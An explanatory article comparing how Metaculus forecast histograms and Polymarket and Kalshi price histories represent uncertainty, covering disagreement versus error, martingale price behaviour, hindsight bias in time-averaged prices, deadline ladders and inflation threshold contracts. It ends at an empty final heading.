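The total uncertainty in a survey of inflation forecasts has no upper limit, but for a yes-or-no event the mean probability fixes it, at 0.25 when the mean is 50%. That total is the sum of disagreement and the average p(1−p), so when one is larger the other must be smaller. Among crowds with the same mean, the one that disagrees most therefore has the members who are, on average, most confident about the outcome.

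### Does disagreement predict error?

Even if nobody can say what the spread means, a wide spread could be a sign that the forecast is less reliable. Dai and colleagues sorted their test questions by the spread of the human histograms and found that Brier scores got worse as the spread grew. But only 420 of the 1,614 test questions came from Metaculus. The rest came from Polymarket, where the spread reflects one price moving over time, so the result is mostly not about disagreement among forecasters.

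The link between disagreement and error also has an explanation that has nothing to do with reliability. If a crowd's mean forecast is 5%, its forecasts can't be very spread out, because none can go below zero and nearly all of them have to be low. A calibrated forecast of 5% has an expected Brier score of about 0.05, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. Sorting questions by spread therefore puts many of those with low expected error at the low-spread end. Error would rise with disagreement even if the spread added no information beyond the mean.

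*When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) found this kind of effect among AI systems that forecast prices. The systems' average error was 10.3 percentage points when they agreed most and 21.1 when they agreed least. But a rule that predicted no change in the price had errors of 9.9 and 21.2 points on the same cases. The systems disagreed more when prices were about to move a lot, and their advantage over the rule was no larger when they agreed.

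A fair test on Metaculus would compare questions that have the same mean forecast but different spreads. Take questions where the mean is 70%. If the crowd is calibrated, the Brier score is 0.21 whether the histogram is wide or narrow. The possible departures from this are informative:

| How often events happen when the mean is 70% and the spread is wide | Brier score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
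| 80% | 0.17 | People hold different evidence, and the average is too cautious |
| 70% | 0.21 | The spread adds nothing to the mean |
| 60% | 0.25 | The average is overconfident on contested questions |

The first row follows from the model of Satopää and colleagues, in which averaging calibrated forecasts based on different evidence gives a number too close to the background probability. For Metaculus that probability is about 36%, the share of roughly 900 binary questions that resolved Yes in an analysis cited by MetaculR. The first row is also the one row where greater disagreement goes with smaller errors.

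There is some indirect evidence that this effect is small on Metaculus. The retired Metaculus Prediction, which extremised the crowd's forecast, was barely more accurate than the Community Prediction. However, the Metaculus Prediction also weighted forecasters by track record, and an average over all questions could hide a larger gain on the contested ones.

We can test the spread against later changes in forecasts as well as against outcomes. Someone who is unsure of the probability should change their forecast a lot when evidence arrives, as the person with the bent coin did. If a wide histogram reflects that kind of doubt, the Community Prediction should later move further on questions with wide histograms than on questions with the same mean and narrow histograms. The AI systems' disagreement predicted larger price movements, which is mildly encouraging. But a crowd's median can also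 move because people return to the site and replace old forecasts, so the test would work best on forecasts that people had recently made or reaffirmed.

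## What does the spread of prices over time tell us?

Polymarket has no individual forecasts, so researchers who want a distribution usually use the history of a contract's price.

### From a price history to a distribution

A price histogram shows the fraction of recorded prices that fall in each one-cent bin. The prices are recorded at a fixed interval, such as every hour, over a window such as the contract's first month or its whole life. Their mean is the time-averaged price.

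The measured spread of prices usually depends most on the time window chosen. Suppose a contract trades at 30 cents for sixty days, then news lifts it to 80 cents, where it stays for another thirty days.

| Window | Time-averaged price | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 days | 30 cents | 0 |
| Whole 90 days | 47 cents | 24 cents |
| Last 60 days | 55 cents | 25 cents |
| Last 30 days | 80 cents | 0 |

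The contract never traded at 47 or 55 cents. The Beta curve with the same mean and variance as the whole price history is roughly Beta(1.6, 1.9), which peaks around 40 cents, where the histogram is empty. Dai and colleagues treat price histograms and forecast histograms as the same kind of data, and they use prices from a contract's opening to its close.

The sampling interval depends partly on what data is available. If a researcher asks Polymarket for a contract's full history, the default is one price every 12 hours, and intervals shorter than three hours go back only 30 days. Joining 12-hour and hourly prices requires weighting each price by the time it covers. For the contract above, the joined series would have 120 prices from the first sixty days and 720 from the last thirty, and its unweighted average would be 73 cents instead of 47. It is better to measure the time each price covers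 from the gaps between timestamps than to rely on the labelled interval, because a request for an interval that Polymarket no longer stores can return a few scattered prices still labelled with that interval.

Long sampling intervals also leave it to chance whether a brief price move is recorded. If a false rumour sends a price from 10 to 60 cents for one hour in a month, hourly sampling gives that hour its correct weight of about 0.1% of the histogram. Sampling every 12 hours has only a one-in-twelve chance of recording the move, and if it does, the move makes up 1.7% of the histogram.

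When few people trade, the last trade price can stay the same for days and then jump, even if opinions changed gradually. It can also move when opinions haven't changed. If the best bid is 34 cents and the best ask is 40, a buyer followed by a seller produces trades at 40 and then 34, and a histogram of trade prices has two spikes. Partly for this reason, *Volatility in Prediction Markets* (Xi, Moallemi and colleagues, 2026) uses the midpoint between the best bid and ask for Kalshi contracts. But Xi and colleagues found that midpoints near 0 and 1 keep shifting even when there is little trading.

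Some researchers weight prices by trading volume instead of time. If nine-tenths of the shares traded in the 90-day contract changed hands after the news, the volume-weighted mean is 75 cents. This is the average price paid per share, whereas the time-weighted mean is the average price somebody would see if they looked at random moments. Weighting by volume makes the busiest periods count for more, and these usually come just after news.

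### Why a rational price has no drift

If traders expected a contract that costs 30 cents today to cost 35 cents tomorrow on average, they would buy it today until the gap was no larger than fees and interest. Apart from those, a rational price therefore equals the average of the prices it might have next. Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale. For example, if a poll due tomorrow is equally likely to move a 30-cent price up to 45 cents or down to some lower price, the lower price must be 15 cents, because the average has to be 30.

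A price without drift can fall almost every day. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening within 100 days, and the risk is the same each day. If it doesn't happen on the first day, the price falls by a quarter of a cent. The 0.36% chance that it does happen that day, which would raise the price by 70 cents, exactly offsets this fall. If the event never happens, the price falls to about 16 cents by day 50 and to zero by day 100. Many Polymarket contracts are on whether something will happen by a deadline, so a price that only falls isn't a sign that traders are making a mistake.

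The lack of drift also limits how much a price should move. Augenblick and Rabin (2021) showed in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* that if a rational price starts at p and ends at 0 or 1, its squared changes add up on average to p(1−p), the initial uncertainty about the event.

Let p be today's price and q tomorrow's, where the average of q is p. The expected squared change is the average of (q−p)², which equals the average of q² minus p². Event uncertainty is p − p² today and q − q² tomorrow, and tomorrow's value is on average p minus the average of q². Its expected fall is therefore also the average of q² minus p², so the expected squared change equals the expected fall in event uncertainty at every step. Over the whole life of a contract that opens at p, event uncertainty falls from p(1−p) to zero, so the squared changes add up to p(1−p) on average.

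One of Augenblick and Rabin's examples is a politician who will win an election unless they make a gaffe beforehand. In the version below, they have a 50% chance of a gaffe in each of the last three weeks.

| What happens | Chance | Probability of winning, week by week | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gaffe | 1/8 | 12.5%, 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.328 |
| Gaffe in the first week | 1/2 | 12.5%, 0% | 0.016 |
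| Gaffe in the second week | 1/4 | 12.5%, 25%, 0% | 0.078 |
| Gaffe in the third week | 1/8 | 12.5%, 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.328 |
| Average, weighted by chance | | | 0.109 |

The average is 0.125 × 0.875, as the identity requires, though the total for one path can be 21 times the total for another.

The identity holds at any sampling interval, so weekly and hourly prices should give the same total on average. Noise in the recorded prices makes the total larger the more often they are sampled. If each recorded price has an independent error of typically 1 cent, every squared change is 0.0002 too large on average. Over 30 days, that adds 0.006 to the total for daily prices and 0.144 for hourly prices. The expected total for a contract that opened at 30 cents is only 0.21, so hourly sampling would make it about two-thirds too high.

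### The same odds, two different histograms

The identity fixes how much a price should move in total, but not when, and the shape of a price histogram depends on the timing. Suppose two contracts both open at 30 cents, last ten days and end as Yes. One is about a jury's verdict, which comes at the end of the last day with no hints beforehand. The other is about a slow vote count, with new results every day.

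| | Verdict on the last day | Results every day |
|---|---|---|
| Daily prices in cents | 30 on all ten days | 30, 38, 45, 41, 52, 60, 55, 70, 82, 91 |
| Event uncertainty at the start | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Expected sum of squared changes | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Actual sum, including the final move to 100 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Time-averaged price | 30 cents | 56 cents |
| Standard deviation of the histogram | 0 | 19 cents |

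The verdict contract's histogram has a spike because traders learned nothing for ten days. The spike doesn't show that they were sure of the odds of a guilty verdict, and the wide spread of election prices doesn't show that they were very unsure of the odds in the election. They might have been equally unsure about both.

The standard deviation of 19 cents is typical when news arrives steadily. If event uncertainty falls at a constant rate until the deadline, the variance of the price histogram averages p(1−p)/6, where p is the opening price. For an opening price of 30 cents, that is 0.035, or a standard deviation of about 19 cents. The formula doesn't depend on what traders know about the right probability. Similarly, if the event never happens, prices for the contract with the same risk every day have a mean of 16 cents and a standard deviation of 9 cents, even if everyone knew the exact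 daily risk from the start.

Xi and colleagues tested how steadily news arrives. They note that a price alone doesn't show how likely it is to change, since a contract at 50 cents may have a quiet month ahead or a decisive announcement an hour away. Their simplest model assumes that uncertainty about the event resolves at a constant rate, so for a price p, the expected squared change over the next hour is p(1−p) divided by the number of hours left. At 50 cents, the typical hourly move is 5 cents with 100 hours left and 25 cents with four hours left.

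They compared this formula with other methods on about 6.8 million hourly prices from 41,348 Kalshi contracts. Although it has no adjustable parameters, it predicted the range of the next hour's price better than GARCH, a standard method in finance that forecasts volatility from past price changes. Its average score was 0.646, against 0.736 for GARCH (lower is better). Adding the bid-ask gap and trading volume improved the score to 0.623.

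The assumption that information is released evenly is wrong in one important respect, though. Hourly moves grew sharply in the last hours of a contract, as the formula predicts, but until the last day they stayed about the same size when they should have been growing slowly. The pattern also varied by subject. In economics, hours with large price moves made up 4.9% of all hours but only 3.0% of trading. Xi and colleagues think this is because traders absorb public information gradually before a scheduled release, such as inflation figures. Economics was the only major subject in which trading was not concentrated in the hours with large moves. In sports, most of the risk comes in jumps during the match. If price histograms are wider for one subject than for another, the difference might therefore mainly reflect when news arrives.

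Prices can reveal uncertainty about the probability, but only across many similar contracts. Suppose a hundred contracts are each on the next toss of a different bent coin, and traders know only that each coin's bias comes from Beta(3,2). Every contract trades at 60 cents. If somebody then publishes the biases, each price jumps to its own coin's bias, and the hundred new prices follow the Beta(3,2) distribution. The history of any one contract shows only two prices, 60 cents and the new one. Contracts on elections and wars aren't interchangeable in this way, so a researcher would have to group contracts that merely look similar.

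### Do real prices move too much?

The identity lets us test rationality without knowing the right probability. If the probabilities are rational, the sum of their squared changes across many forecasts or contracts, divided by the total fall in event uncertainty, should be close to 1. A higher ratio means that the probabilities moved more than the news justified. Augenblick and Rabin calculated this ratio for three kinds of probability in a 2019 working version of their article.

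| Probabilities | Size of the data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Individual forecasts of world events, 2011–2014 | 3,408 people, 291 events | 1.20 |
| FanGraphs, an algorithm that estimates the chance of winning a baseball game after each play | 11,753 games | 0.93 |
| Prices on Betfair, a British betting exchange, during sports matches | 286,257 events | 1.05 |

Individual people changed their forecasts about 20% too much, and those who did so in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second. Random slips probably don't explain this, because they would typically have to be 13 percentage points for a forecast near 50%. Betfair prices came much closer to the ideal, and the ratio fell to 1.01 when Augenblick and Rabin left out very small trades. This suggests that trading cancels out some of the excess movement in individual opinions. But Betfair's prices came from live sport, where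 information is public and frequent, and the ratio for American football was still 1.16.

A ratio near 1 can also result from two errors that cancel out. Noise pushes the ratio up, while prices too close to 50 cents push it down. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that political prices were often too close to 50% on Kalshi, with the same pattern on Polymarket. Suppose contracts that trade at 70 cents pay out 75% of the time. Their prices must then rise by a predictable 5 cents on average before they end. If each goes straight from 70 cents to its outcome, the expected squared change is 0.75 × 0.09 + 0.25 × 0.49, or 0.19, instead of 0.21, which gives a ratio of 0.90. Qin and Yang found an error in the same direction across Polymarket as a whole, with unlikely outcomes costing too much and likely ones too little.

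Other evidence suggests that prices overreact to minor news and underreact to major news. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found this pattern in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) found underreaction in live sports markets on Kalshi, where prices moved in the right direction after a score or a turnover, but by less than a statistical model of the game implied. Overreaction widens the histogram by making prices wobble when little has happened. Underreaction makes prices stop at intermediate levels on the way to the right one, and those stops appear in the histogram as if they were separate opinions.

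There is less evidence on Polymarket's political contracts. Clinton and Huang (2025), in *Prediction Markets?*, studied more than 2,500 contracts on four exchanges, including Polymarket, in the last five weeks of the 2024 American campaign. Daily price changes were either weakly correlated from one day to the next or negatively correlated, in which case a rise tended to be followed by a fall. Noise and overreaction would produce negative correlation. Prices for identical contracts also differed between exchanges, so the same event would have a different price histogram on each.

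Within a day, prices may tend to keep moving in the same direction. Qin and Yang found that, at prices between 20 and 80 cents, purchases tend to follow purchases and sales tend to follow sales. They attribute this to professional traders who post most of the waiting orders and adjust their prices slowly and strategically. If so, a price could move gradually in one direction for some time after news, then partly reverse over the following days.

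The test needs many contracts because a single price path can almost never prove that traders are irrational. Augenblick and Rabin proved that if a rational price starts at 50 cents, the sum of its squared changes, with prices in dollars, has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 5. Their calculations suggest that the actual 5% threshold is about 1.31. A price would have to move between 40 and 60 cents 33 times to reach even 1.31. A single path that moves very little doesn't prove irrationality either, since a politician who avoids gaffes for a year will have a smooth, slowly rising probability of winning.

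### The hindsight problem

Averaging prices over time causes a more serious problem when researchers use the average as a forecast, because the average includes prices set after news that nobody had when the contract opened.

Suppose a price stays at 50 cents for the first half of the window. News then moves it to 90 or 10 cents with equal probability, and the price moves toward the eventual outcome 90% of the time. We can score this price in three ways.

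| What the researcher scores | Calculation | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The opening price of 50 cents | 0.5² | 0.25 |
| The time-averaged price, 70 or 30 cents | 0.9 × 0.3² + 0.1 × 0.7² | 0.13 |
| The price at each moment, with the scores then averaged over time | (0.25 + 0.09) / 2 | 0.17 |

The score of 0.13 doesn't belong to any forecast that was available, because the price was never 70 or 30 cents. The best available forecast scored 0.25 before the news and 0.09 after it. The time-averaged price is also badly calibrated, because events with an average price of 70 cents happen 90% of the time. A researcher who saw only the averages would conclude that traders were too cautious, although they were perfectly calibrated throughout.

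The last two scores differ because, with squared errors, the average of the scores over any price path equals the score of the average price plus the variance of the price over the window. Here the price is always 20 cents from its average, so the variance is 0.04, which is the difference between 0.17 and 0.13. A wider price histogram means a larger variance, so the score of the average price understates the market's average squared error by more.

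A score of 0.17 is a fair summary of how good the price was at a random moment in the window, but it depends on where the window ends. Contracts often stay open after the outcome is public, while UMA settles them. If the price in the example then spent a final third of the window at 0 or 100 cents, the average of the scores would fall to 0.11 and the score of the time-averaged price to 0.06, although nobody's forecasts had improved. Dai and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.061 for human forecasters, using the mean crowd forecast. The equivalent for a Polymarket contract would be a time-averaged price, so part of the apparent accuracy may be hindsight. Metaculus avoids the worst of this by averaging a forecaster's scores over time rather than their forecasts.

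*Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026) leaves out the last 48 hours of prices before a contract resolves, when the price converges on the outcome. That is sensible for a study of how prices react to news. In a test of accuracy, though, the cutoff still depends on hindsight if the event could happen at any time, because nobody knew in advance when the contract would resolve. It is safer to score the price at a fixed time after the contract opens, such as day seven.

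### Comparing like with like

Researchers often compare a histogram of Metaculus forecasts, which shows how much people disagree, with a histogram of Polymarket prices, which shows how much one price varied over time. A fair comparison needs the same kind of spread for both, either over time or across people.

The spread over time is the easier one to match, because a researcher can sample the Community Prediction at the same interval and over the same dates as the Polymarket price. But the Community Prediction doesn't move much until enough forecasters have updated, while a price can move as soon as one well-funded trader trades on the news. The Metaculus history therefore tends to have fewer and larger steps, and its histogram may be narrower only because forecasters didn't return to the site.

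To measure the spread of beliefs across Polymarket traders, a researcher has to work out what each trader believed. The public blockchain records every trade, including which account bought or sold, when and at what price. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* took 173.7 million trades directly from the blockchain because Polymarket's trade feed often mislabels purchases and sales. The direction of a trade matters because someone who buys Yes at 40 cents presumably believes the probability is above 40%, while someone who sells at that price presumably believes it is lower.

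To turn these limits into a probability for each account, the researcher has to guess how much money the owner has. Under logarithmic utility, the rule used earlier to link a trader's belief to the size of their bet, an account that holds 440 Yes shares at a price of 65 cents implies a belief of 75% if its owner has $1,000 and 66% if the owner has $10,000. The blockchain doesn't show the owner's other savings or which accounts belong to the same person. The researcher should also leave out accounts that post both buy and sell orders all day, because their holdings are weak evidence of what anyone believes. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe cite a public dataset of Polymarket users, last updated in July 2026, that may be a useful starting point. Even a careful reconstruction would be much rougher than a Metaculus histogram, which shows probabilities that people stated directly.

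| Spread | Platform | How to build it | What can make it wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across people | Metaculus | Sort all standing forecasts at one moment into a forecast histogram | Different information, errors, different readings of the question, forecasts that people haven't updated |
| Across people | Polymarket | Estimate each account's belief from its trades on the blockchain | The same causes, plus hedging and wrong guesses about traders' wealth |
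| Over time | Metaculus | Record the Community Prediction at a fixed interval | News, and changes in who has forecast recently |
| Over time | Polymarket | Record the midpoint at the same interval and over the same dates | News, noise from thin trading, overreaction |

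## Can either platform give a distribution over dates and quantities?

The histograms so far show how much forecasters or prices differed over the probability of a single yes/no event. People often want a distribution over outcomes instead, such as the date a war starts or next month's inflation figure. Outcomes can test a distribution like that. A war that starts in May is evidence against a curve with nearly all its weight on March, whereas no single outcome can show whether the spread around a 30% forecast was right. Polymarket offers such distributions indirectly, through sets of related contracts, while Metaculus asks people to draw them.

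### Reading a deadline ladder

Polymarket listed 63 contracts on whether the United States would strike Iran, with deadlines from 11 January to 31 December 2026. On 21 February, a week before the strike, the 28 February contract traded at 20 cents, the 31 March contract at 63 cents and the 31 December contract at 75 cents. A strike by 28 February is also a strike by 31 December, so the prices form a rising curve that gives the chance of a strike by each date.

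A contract with a later deadline should never cost less than one on the same event with an earlier deadline. If the earlier contract cost 40 cents and the later one 36, anyone could buy No on the earlier and Yes on the later for 96 cents and be sure to get at least a dollar. Fan and colleagues found a later deadline priced more than 2 cents below an earlier one on only 0.6% of ladder-days (one ladder on one day). They correct such cases with isotonic regression, which finds the closest set of prices that never falls as the deadline gets later, so 40 and 36 would become 38 and 38.

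Subtracting each price from the next gives the chance of a strike between the two dates. Dividing each price by the final one gives the chance of a strike by that date if there is one by the end of the year.

| Period | Price of the contract that ends then | Chance of a strike in the period | Chance of a strike by then, if one comes by 31 December | Implied risk per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 28 February | 0.20 | 20% | 27% | 3.1% |
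| 1–31 March | 0.63 | 43% | 84% | 2.5% |
| April to December | 0.75 | 12% | 100% | 0.14% |
| Later or never | | 25% | | |

Traders gave a strike a 75% chance by the end of the year, and a 27% chance of coming by 28 February if it came by then. Someone who saw only the 20-cent price might have concluded that they thought a strike unlikely.

The prices do not directly give probabilities for dates between the deadlines. Fan and colleagues estimate these by assuming that the risk is the same every day from one deadline to the next, as in the last column. On that assumption, the three prices imply a 44% chance of a strike by 14 March and a median date of about 19 March. A straight line between the prices for the deadlines on either side of 14 March would give 39%.

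### How far ahead did prices point to real events?

Fan and colleagues applied this approach to geopolitical conflicts. They took the 208 events that they had dated by news reports, all unscheduled, such as strikes, ceasefires and talks. For each event, they looked at the contracts it resolved as Yes and counted the market as correct if the most heavily traded of these cost at least 50 cents. They compared these events with 51 interest-rate decisions by five central banks, which were made on dates traders knew in advance.

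| Time before the news | Unscheduled events priced at 50 cents or more | Central-bank decisions priced at 50 cents or more |
|---|---|---|
| Seven days | 43% | 98% |
| One day | 56% | 100% |

The percentages exclude events whose contract wasn't yet trading, so the 56% is 109 of 193 events. The share rose to 64% six hours before the report and 78% one minute before. Some of that late rise may come from earlier reports that the researchers missed.

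One day before the event, the median price was 97 cents for talks, meetings and calls, but only 32 cents for both military strikes and ceasefires. The median at that point also varied with the contract's deadline. It was 10 cents for contracts that expired within a day of the event and 78 cents for those with at least 90 days left.

The 56% measures how often prices gave a clear warning, which is different from how accurate they were. If a hundred conflicts each have a 30% chance of breaking out tomorrow and the market correctly prices them all at 30 cents, about thirty will break out, and this test will count every one as a miss. Even perfect prices can't give a clear warning of an event that is hard to foresee. Central banks usually signal their decisions beforehand, so the comparison mixes the effect of a known date with that of an unusually predictable choice.

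### How much do prices say about timing?

Fan and colleagues used the log score to separate information about whether an event happens from information about when. The 20% chance of a strike by 28 February is the 75% chance of a strike by year end multiplied by the 27% chance that, if one happened by then, it would come by 28 February. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the score splits exactly into a part for each kind of information.

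They compared each part with a benchmark. The benchmark for whether the event would happen was how often events in other ladders with similar horizons had happened. The benchmark for when it would happen kept the market's chance of the event but spread it over the remaining time with the same risk every day. On 21 February, the timing benchmark would have given a strike by 28 February only a 3% chance, so the 20-cent price contained information about the date.

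Across the study's 12,573 ladder-days, after wash trades were removed, prices beat the benchmark by 0.25 bits on whether the event would happen and by 0.04 bits on when. A gain of one bit means giving twice as much probability to what happened, so these gains amount to giving it about 19% and 3% more. Timing made up 13% of the information in prices.

This share is low partly because the timing score is zero for events that never happened, which account for two thirds of the ladder-days. On the other third, prices gave only 0.11 bits of information about when the event would happen. Nearly all of the timing information came from days when the event had at least a 50% chance. When the chance was below 20%, prices predicted timing worse than the constant-risk benchmark.

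The 338 ladders came from only 45 conflicts or storylines, so the estimate is also imprecise. Prices reduced the timing part of the log loss by 9%, with a 95% interval from a 7% increase to a 26% reduction. The reduction was 18%, with an interval from 8% to 26%, against a benchmark that had learned how quickly such events usually happen. The prices probably contain some information about dates, but not much.

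Prices on the Iran ladder were wrong in both directions. On 14 January the contract for a strike by 31 January reached 78 cents, and it later resolved No. The contract for a strike by 28 February traded near 60 cents on 30 January but had fallen to 7 cents by the day before the strike. Fan and colleagues put traders' total gains and losses from timing at $836 million, compared with $662 million from whether events would happen.

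They also read a date from each ladder one day before the event, using the first deadline priced at 50 cents or more. Of 50 events, 42 had such a deadline, and it typically fell 18 days after the event. This gap is less bad than it looks, because the day before an unannounced event, almost any honest forecast will have its median later than tomorrow. A constant risk of 4% a day, which is very high for a war, puts the median about 17 days away.

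### Warnings for the coming week

The price of the first contract to expire after the next seven days can overstate the probability that an event will happen within those days. If the contract's deadline is much later, its price also covers the extra time. On 21 February, the contract for a strike by 31 March was priced at 63 cents, while the ladder implied a 44% probability of a strike by 14 March.

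Fan and colleagues compared the two readings on all their ladder-days, 3.9% of which came within a week before the event.

| Reading | Share of events it gave at least 50% | Share of those warnings that were right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contract that expires after the week | 43.5% | 24.1% | 0.062 |
| Whole ladder | 18.8% | 44.5% | 0.033 |

Using the whole ladder instead of the single contract nearly halves the Brier score. However, always forecasting 3.9%, the rate at which the events occurred, would have scored about 0.038, which is only slightly worse than the ladder and much better than the single contract. Nobody knew that rate in advance, but a forecaster could have guessed that such events are rare.

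### Threshold contracts on inflation

Contracts can also differ by quantity instead of date. Kalshi lists contracts on whether monthly US inflation will exceed 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.4% and so on. Prices should fall as the threshold rises, and the difference between two neighbouring prices is the implied chance that inflation lands between their thresholds.

Suppose the contracts for "above 0.1%", "above 0.2%", "above 0.3%" and "above 0.4%" cost 80, 55, 25 and 8 cents. The chance of inflation at or below 0.1% is then 20%, and the next three ranges have chances of 25%, 30% and 17%. The chance of inflation above 0.4% is 8%. Angelini does this calculation for Kalshi prices at seven moments from 30 days to one hour before each release. If stale prices produce a negative chance for a range, he sets it to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 100%.

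To calculate a mean, he places each range's probability at its midpoint and chooses a point for the open range at the top, which has no midpoint. In the example, putting the top 8% at 0.45% gives a mean of 0.22% and a standard deviation of 0.12 points. Putting it at 0.65% barely changes the mean, to 0.23%, but raises the standard deviation by about a third, to 0.16 points.

Angelini compared the means with simple forecasts based on past inflation. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in percentage points. Core inflation leaves out food and energy prices.

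| Forecast | Headline inflation | Core inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean from Kalshi prices | 0.169 | 0.118 |
| Previous month's figure | 0.331 | 0.122 |
| Average of the last three months | 0.280 | 0.114 |
| Average of the last six months | 0.274 | 0.111 |

Kalshi was clearly better than the averages for headline inflation and slightly worse for core inflation. Its means stayed close to the median forecast of economists polled by Reuters, even after a month in which inflation had surprised them, but the upper part of the distribution changed. When the previous figure was 0.1 percentage points above the economists' forecast, the market's probability of inflation above 0.3% was about 4.7 percentage points higher, after allowing for the economists' new forecast.

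Angelini argues that the distribution can give warnings that a single forecast misses. Headline inflation exceeded 0.4% in 13 of 40 releases. An hour before the release, the economists' median and the Kalshi mean were each above 0.4% in 8 of those 13, with no false alarms. Kalshi's probability that inflation would exceed 0.4% was at least 50% in 10 of the 13, with one false alarm.

That is a net gain of one correct answer in 40. The rule also uses little of the distribution, since a 50% chance of exceeding 0.4% just means that the market's median is at least about 0.4%. Its advantage over the mean may come partly from the use of midpoints to calculate the mean. The US government publishes monthly inflation to one decimal place, so a figure above 0.2% and no higher than 0.3% can only be 0.3%, but the midpoint method counts it as 0.25%. If the contracts settle on the published figure, this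 would make the mean about 0.05 percentage points too low. Consistent with this, headline inflation was on average 0.049 points above the Kalshi mean.

The tails are the weakest part of these distributions. A week before the release, the third of cases with the lowest tail risk gave inflation above 0.4% an average chance of about 0%, but inflation exceeded 0.4% in 5 of those 25 cases. This is probably because Kalshi sometimes listed no threshold that high. If the highest contract is for 0.3%, the method puts all the probability above 0.3% at about 0.35%, leaving none above 0.4%.

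### Drawing a curve on Metaculus

Metaculus began asking for distributions over dates and quantities in December 2016. Metaculus' *Me-calculus* (2016) explains that each forecaster spreads a fixed amount of probability over a range, and scores more by putting more of it on the value that occurs. One such question asked when the World Health Organization would next declare an international health emergency, and it resolved as 23 July 2022.

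Metaculus forecasters draw a curve using one slider that moves the peak and two that change the shape. The basic curve is a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with heavier tails than the normal distribution. According to *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024), a person can combine up to five of these, and Metaculus chooses whether the scale is linear or logarithmic. Somebody who expects a vaccine either this winter or not for three years can draw a curve with two peaks.

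If a bound of the range is open, people can also put probability beyond it. A question about vote share has closed bounds at 0 and 100%, because nothing can fall outside them. "When will a SpaceX Super Heavy Booster fly?" had an open upper bound of 29 March 2022 and resolved as later than that. On a date question, the probability beyond an open upper bound covers both "later" and "never", like the 25% left over in the Iran ladder.

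The score is the logarithm of the curve's height at the outcome. With the range scaled to a width of 1, a flat curve has a height of 1 and scores zero, while a curve with a height of 5 at the outcome scores 1.6 before Metaculus rescales it. Metaculus limits the height to about 35. It also adds a flat layer of height 0.01 to every curve, so a forecaster can't lose infinitely many points when the outcome is inside the range. If the outcome is outside the range, Metaculus scores the probability placed beyond the bound as if it were a yes/no forecast.

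### Combining the curves

Metaculus averages people's curves using the same e^√n weights it uses to favour recent forecasts on yes/no questions. For each date, the combined curve gives the weighted mean of everyone's probability that the event happens by then.

Forecasts can also be combined by averaging their quantiles instead of their probabilities, which can give a very different distribution. Suppose one forecaster expects an event around 2030 and another around 2040, each with a standard deviation of one year. Averaging their probabilities gives two peaks and a standard deviation of 5.1 years. Averaging their quantiles, so that the combined median is the mean of the two medians, gives one narrow peak at 2035. Yu, Taylor and Meng note in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining* that averaging probabilities can produce distributions that are too wide. In this example, though,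 averaging quantiles almost rules out both of the dates the forecasters thought most likely.

The wide curve has a variance of 26, with 1 coming from the forecasters' own uncertainty and 25 from their disagreement. A researcher who has the individual curves can separate the two, which isn't possible with yes/no forecasts, and could repeat the comparison that economists made with inflation surveys. The combined curve alone isn't enough, because two people who both drew that wide curve would produce the same average.

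The curves forecasters draw can share the biases of their yes/no forecasts. If people expect dramatic events to happen sooner than they do, as Hoga and Lehmann's results suggest, their date curves will probably also put too much probability on early dates.

### Why a question group need not add up to 100%

Metaculus also has question groups, which put several related questions on one page, such as one for each candidate in an election. Metaculus treats each as an independent question with its own median, and people can answer only some of them. The medians can therefore add up to more or less than 100%, even if every forecaster is consistent.

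| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 60% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Second forecaster | 20% | 50% | 30% | 100% |
| Third forecaster | 30% | 10% | 60% | 100% |
| Median | 30% | 30% | 30% | 90% |

On Polymarket, a total price of 90 cents for the three candidates would attract traders, because buying one Yes share in each would guarantee a dollar. Nobody can profit from the gap on Metaculus. A researcher who needs a distribution can divide each median by their total, which gives 33% for each candidate here, or use a multiple-choice question, on which each person's probabilities must add up to 100%.

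Groups of questions that differ only in their deadlines are safer. If the same people answer every question and each of them gives later deadlines at least as much probability as earlier ones, the medians won't fall as the deadlines get later. They can still fall if different people answer each question. For example, one forecaster who answers only the question with the latest deadline, and gives it a low probability, could pull its median below the previous one.

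### Between the points and in the tails

A ladder or set of thresholds on Polymarket gives probabilities only at the listed points, while a Metaculus curve covers every value in its range.

| | Contract prices | Metaculus curve | Metaculus question group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the listed points | The researcher has to assume a shape, such as a constant daily risk | Forecasters choose the shape | The researcher has to assume a shape |
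| Beyond the last point | One probability for everything further out | One probability if the bound is open | One probability for everything further out |
| What distorts small probabilities | Bid-ask gaps, overpriced longshots, locked-up money | The logistic shape and the flat layer | Rounding and the 0.1% limit |

Adding contracts makes the curve finer but noisier. If each price is typically off by 2 cents, independently of the others, the difference between two prices is typically off by nearly 3 cents. An error of that size matters little for the 43% chance of a strike in March, but it could exceed the chance of a strike in one particular week of the summer. The prices may also come from different times. Fan and colleagues use the price of each contract's last trade, which can be up to three days old.

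A smooth Metaculus curve can look more informative than it is. Suppose a forecaster uses a single symmetrical curve to give a 50% chance of inflation between 4% and 6%. The logistic shape then implies a 0.4% chance of inflation above 10%, about eleven times what a normal distribution with the same middle 50% would give. The forecaster may never have thought about 10% inflation. They could change the 0.4% figure by adding another component, but such outcomes are so rare that the score gives them little reason to.

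Reading the Metaculus curve at Polymarket's deadlines is a better way to compare the platforms on the same event than interpolating between Polymarket's prices, because it requires no assumption about traders' beliefs about the dates between deadlines. For example, the Metaculus probability of a strike by 31 March can be compared directly with the 63-cent price.

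## Which is more accurate?

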